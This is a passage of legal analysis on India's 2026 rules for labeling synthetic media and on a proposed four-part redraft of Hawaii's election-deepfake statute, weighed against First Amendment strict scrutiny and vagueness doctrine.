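The final rules took effect on February 20, 2026, ten days after the government issued them. They cover only audio and visual material that portrays a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. They exclude routine, good-faith editing, such as color correction, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially change the meaning. This exclusion addresses the problem that the term "digital technology" causes in Hawaii and Vermont. Because it depends on how an edit affects meaning, it should remain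 workable longer than a list of permitted programs.

The labeling rule, by contrast, became less specific. The draft required a visible label over at least 10 percent of an image, or a disclaimer during the first 10 percent of an audio recording. The final version requires only that permitted material be "clearly and prominently labelled", according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). The draft rule was easy to apply but excessive, since a one-hour audio drama would have opened with six minutes of disclaimer. The final rule is less burdensome, but platforms have to guess what counts as prominent. The ministry's published answers to common questions may help.

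The final rules draw an awkward line between prohibited and permitted synthetic material. They prohibit some of it outright, including content that falsely depicts people or real events "in a manner likely to deceive". But material counts as synthetic under the rules only if it could pass for a real person or event, so much of it may deceive unless something identifies it as fake. The best reading is that a clear label usually makes an otherwise prohibited item permissible. An impersonation meant to defraud would presumably stay prohibited even if labeled.

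Mistakes about this boundary matter because platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after an order or official notice, which gives them good reason to remove a parody they are unsure about. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes this deadline and the duties to detect such content.

Indian courts can strike down laws for vagueness. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court invalidated a ban on online messages that were "grossly offensive" or caused annoyance, drawing partly on American cases. After the comedian Kunal Kamra sued, the Bombay High Court in 2024 struck down a rule about "fake or false or misleading" information on the government's business. "Likely to deceive" is somewhat more definite, because it refers to a false depiction of a person or event. It is unclear whether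 a court has ruled on the 2026 definition.

### Redrafting Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's law is a good one to redraft because Judge Park identified many separate defects in it. Four changes would address most of them, but each would mean the law no longer covers some fakes that worried the legislature.

The first change replaces "digital technology" with "software that synthesizes a real person's voice or likeness". This meets the objection that the act reached ordinary editing. But it also excludes misleading edits of real footage, such as the 2019 video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that was slowed down to make her sound drunk. Strict scrutiny still applies, because the law still singles out election speech. The state would also have to explain why it restricts synthetic fakes but not equally deceptive edited ones. By itself, this change does very little to protect satirists, who also use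 such software.

The second change narrows the prohibition the most. It replaces the clause about recklessly risking an effect on votes with three requirements. The distributor must know that the person shown did not say or do what the item shows. The distributor must also intend to keep people from casting a valid ballot through false information about the date, place or method of voting. Finally, at least one voter must fail to cast a valid ballot as a result.

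This meets the main vagueness objection because the distributor knows or can check all of these facts except the result. A prosecutor can investigate even the result, because election records show whether a particular person voted, and a person who didn't vote can testify about why. The wording leaves out false statements about who is eligible to vote because the Eighth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* shows how easily those become arguments about law.

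This change would leave large gaps in the act. A fake recording of a candidate confessing to bribery would no longer violate it, and neither would Dawn O'Brien's picture of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Green. The act also wouldn't cover fake announcements that a candidate has withdrawn. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, an AI-made video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was leaving the race. A legislature might reasonably prohibit that kind of lie too, since it is easy to check and potentially very damaging. The harm would then be harder to prove, because a misled voter might still vote, but for someone else.

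If the law requires actual harm, the maker of a fake commits no offense when election officials expose it within an hour and everyone still votes. Dropping the requirement would let the state act sooner, but it would weaken the comparison with fraud that Hawaii needs under strict scrutiny.

The redrafted law would be much easier to defend under strict scrutiny than the original. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. But Hawaii already has a law against knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote, so the state would have to show why that law is not enough for synthetic recordings.

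The third change limits coverage to items that a person sends to at least 500 people in Hawaii, in one message or several similar ones, during the 60 days before an election. This answers Park's objection that the act covered a private message to someone who might not vote in Hawaii. Counting similar messages together matters because robocalls, such as the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, reach people one at a time.

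A threshold of 500 people would exclude a fake sent to a church group of 80, and a distributor could avoid the law by stopping at 499. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to justify that number by more than convenience. The state should also remove the act's special treatment of broadcasters as far as federal law allows, since Park found that the original act discriminated by speaker as well as by content. The new knowledge requirement would already protect a station that did not know an advertisement was fake.

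The last change in the redraft adds an exemption for parody, which the original act lacked. It covers any item that a reasonable viewer would recognize as parody in the form the distributor presented it, including its title and caption. Someone who removes a parody label before reposting a video would therefore be judged on the unlabeled version.

The second change already protects most satirists, so the exemption matters mainly for jokes about voting itself, such as a fake governor telling the other party to vote on Wednesday. A deceiver could try to exploit the exemption by hiding the word "parody" in a caption, but it would not apply if a reasonable viewer failed to recognize the item as a joke. The prosecution should have to prove that an item is not evident parody, and investigators should need a judge's approval before demanding a satirist's records. Without these safeguards, the exemption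 would help no sooner than Vermont's did. The exemption still poses a problem under strict scrutiny because it does not cover satire that fools reasonable viewers, leaving the intent requirement as that satire's only protection.

With all four changes, the offense would read roughly as follows:

> A person commits an offense by distributing to at least 500 people in Hawaii, within 60 days before an election and in one message or several similar ones, an image or recording in which software has synthesized a real person's voice or likeness, if
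>
> 1. the distributor knows that the person depicted did not say or do what is shown;
> 2. the distributor intends to use false information about the date, place or method of voting to keep people from casting a valid ballot;
> 3. at least one voter fails to cast a valid ballot as a result; and
> 4. a reasonable viewer would not recognize the item as parody, given how the distributor presented it.

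The redraft needs no disclaimer rule because someone who clearly labels a recording as fake will seldom intend it to keep people from voting. Dropping the rule also removes the objection that it compels speech.

This version would probably survive a vagueness challenge and would cover little protected speech, but whether it is necessary is much less certain. Calvert (2026) notes in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that one of the milder measures Park considered viable was a database of materially deceptive content. Such a database could work especially well against false voting information, because election officials know the correct dates and places.

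Ordinary images can also spread false voting information. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message, and people sent messages from at least 4,900 phone numbers. A jury convicted him of conspiracy in 2023, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. Although his images served the purpose that Hawaii's redrafted law prohibits, the law would not cover them because they did not synthesize anyone's voice or likeness. The state could fix that by deleting the reference to software, but it would then have a general law on voting fraud, similar to the one it already has.

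If Hawaii's main concern is fake confessions rather than fake polling dates, it could instead give the person depicted a faster civil claim based on defamation law. The claimant would have to prove a false depiction, actual damage to reputation, and knowledge or reckless disregard of the falsity. The claim would cover the bribery recording but not the picture of Trump endorsing Green, unless the endorsement damaged Green's reputation and not just his support. The state would still have to show what the new claim adds to an ordinary defamation suit, and its best answer would be speed. A quick ruling after publication would be easier to defend than an order blocking a video before a court has found it false.
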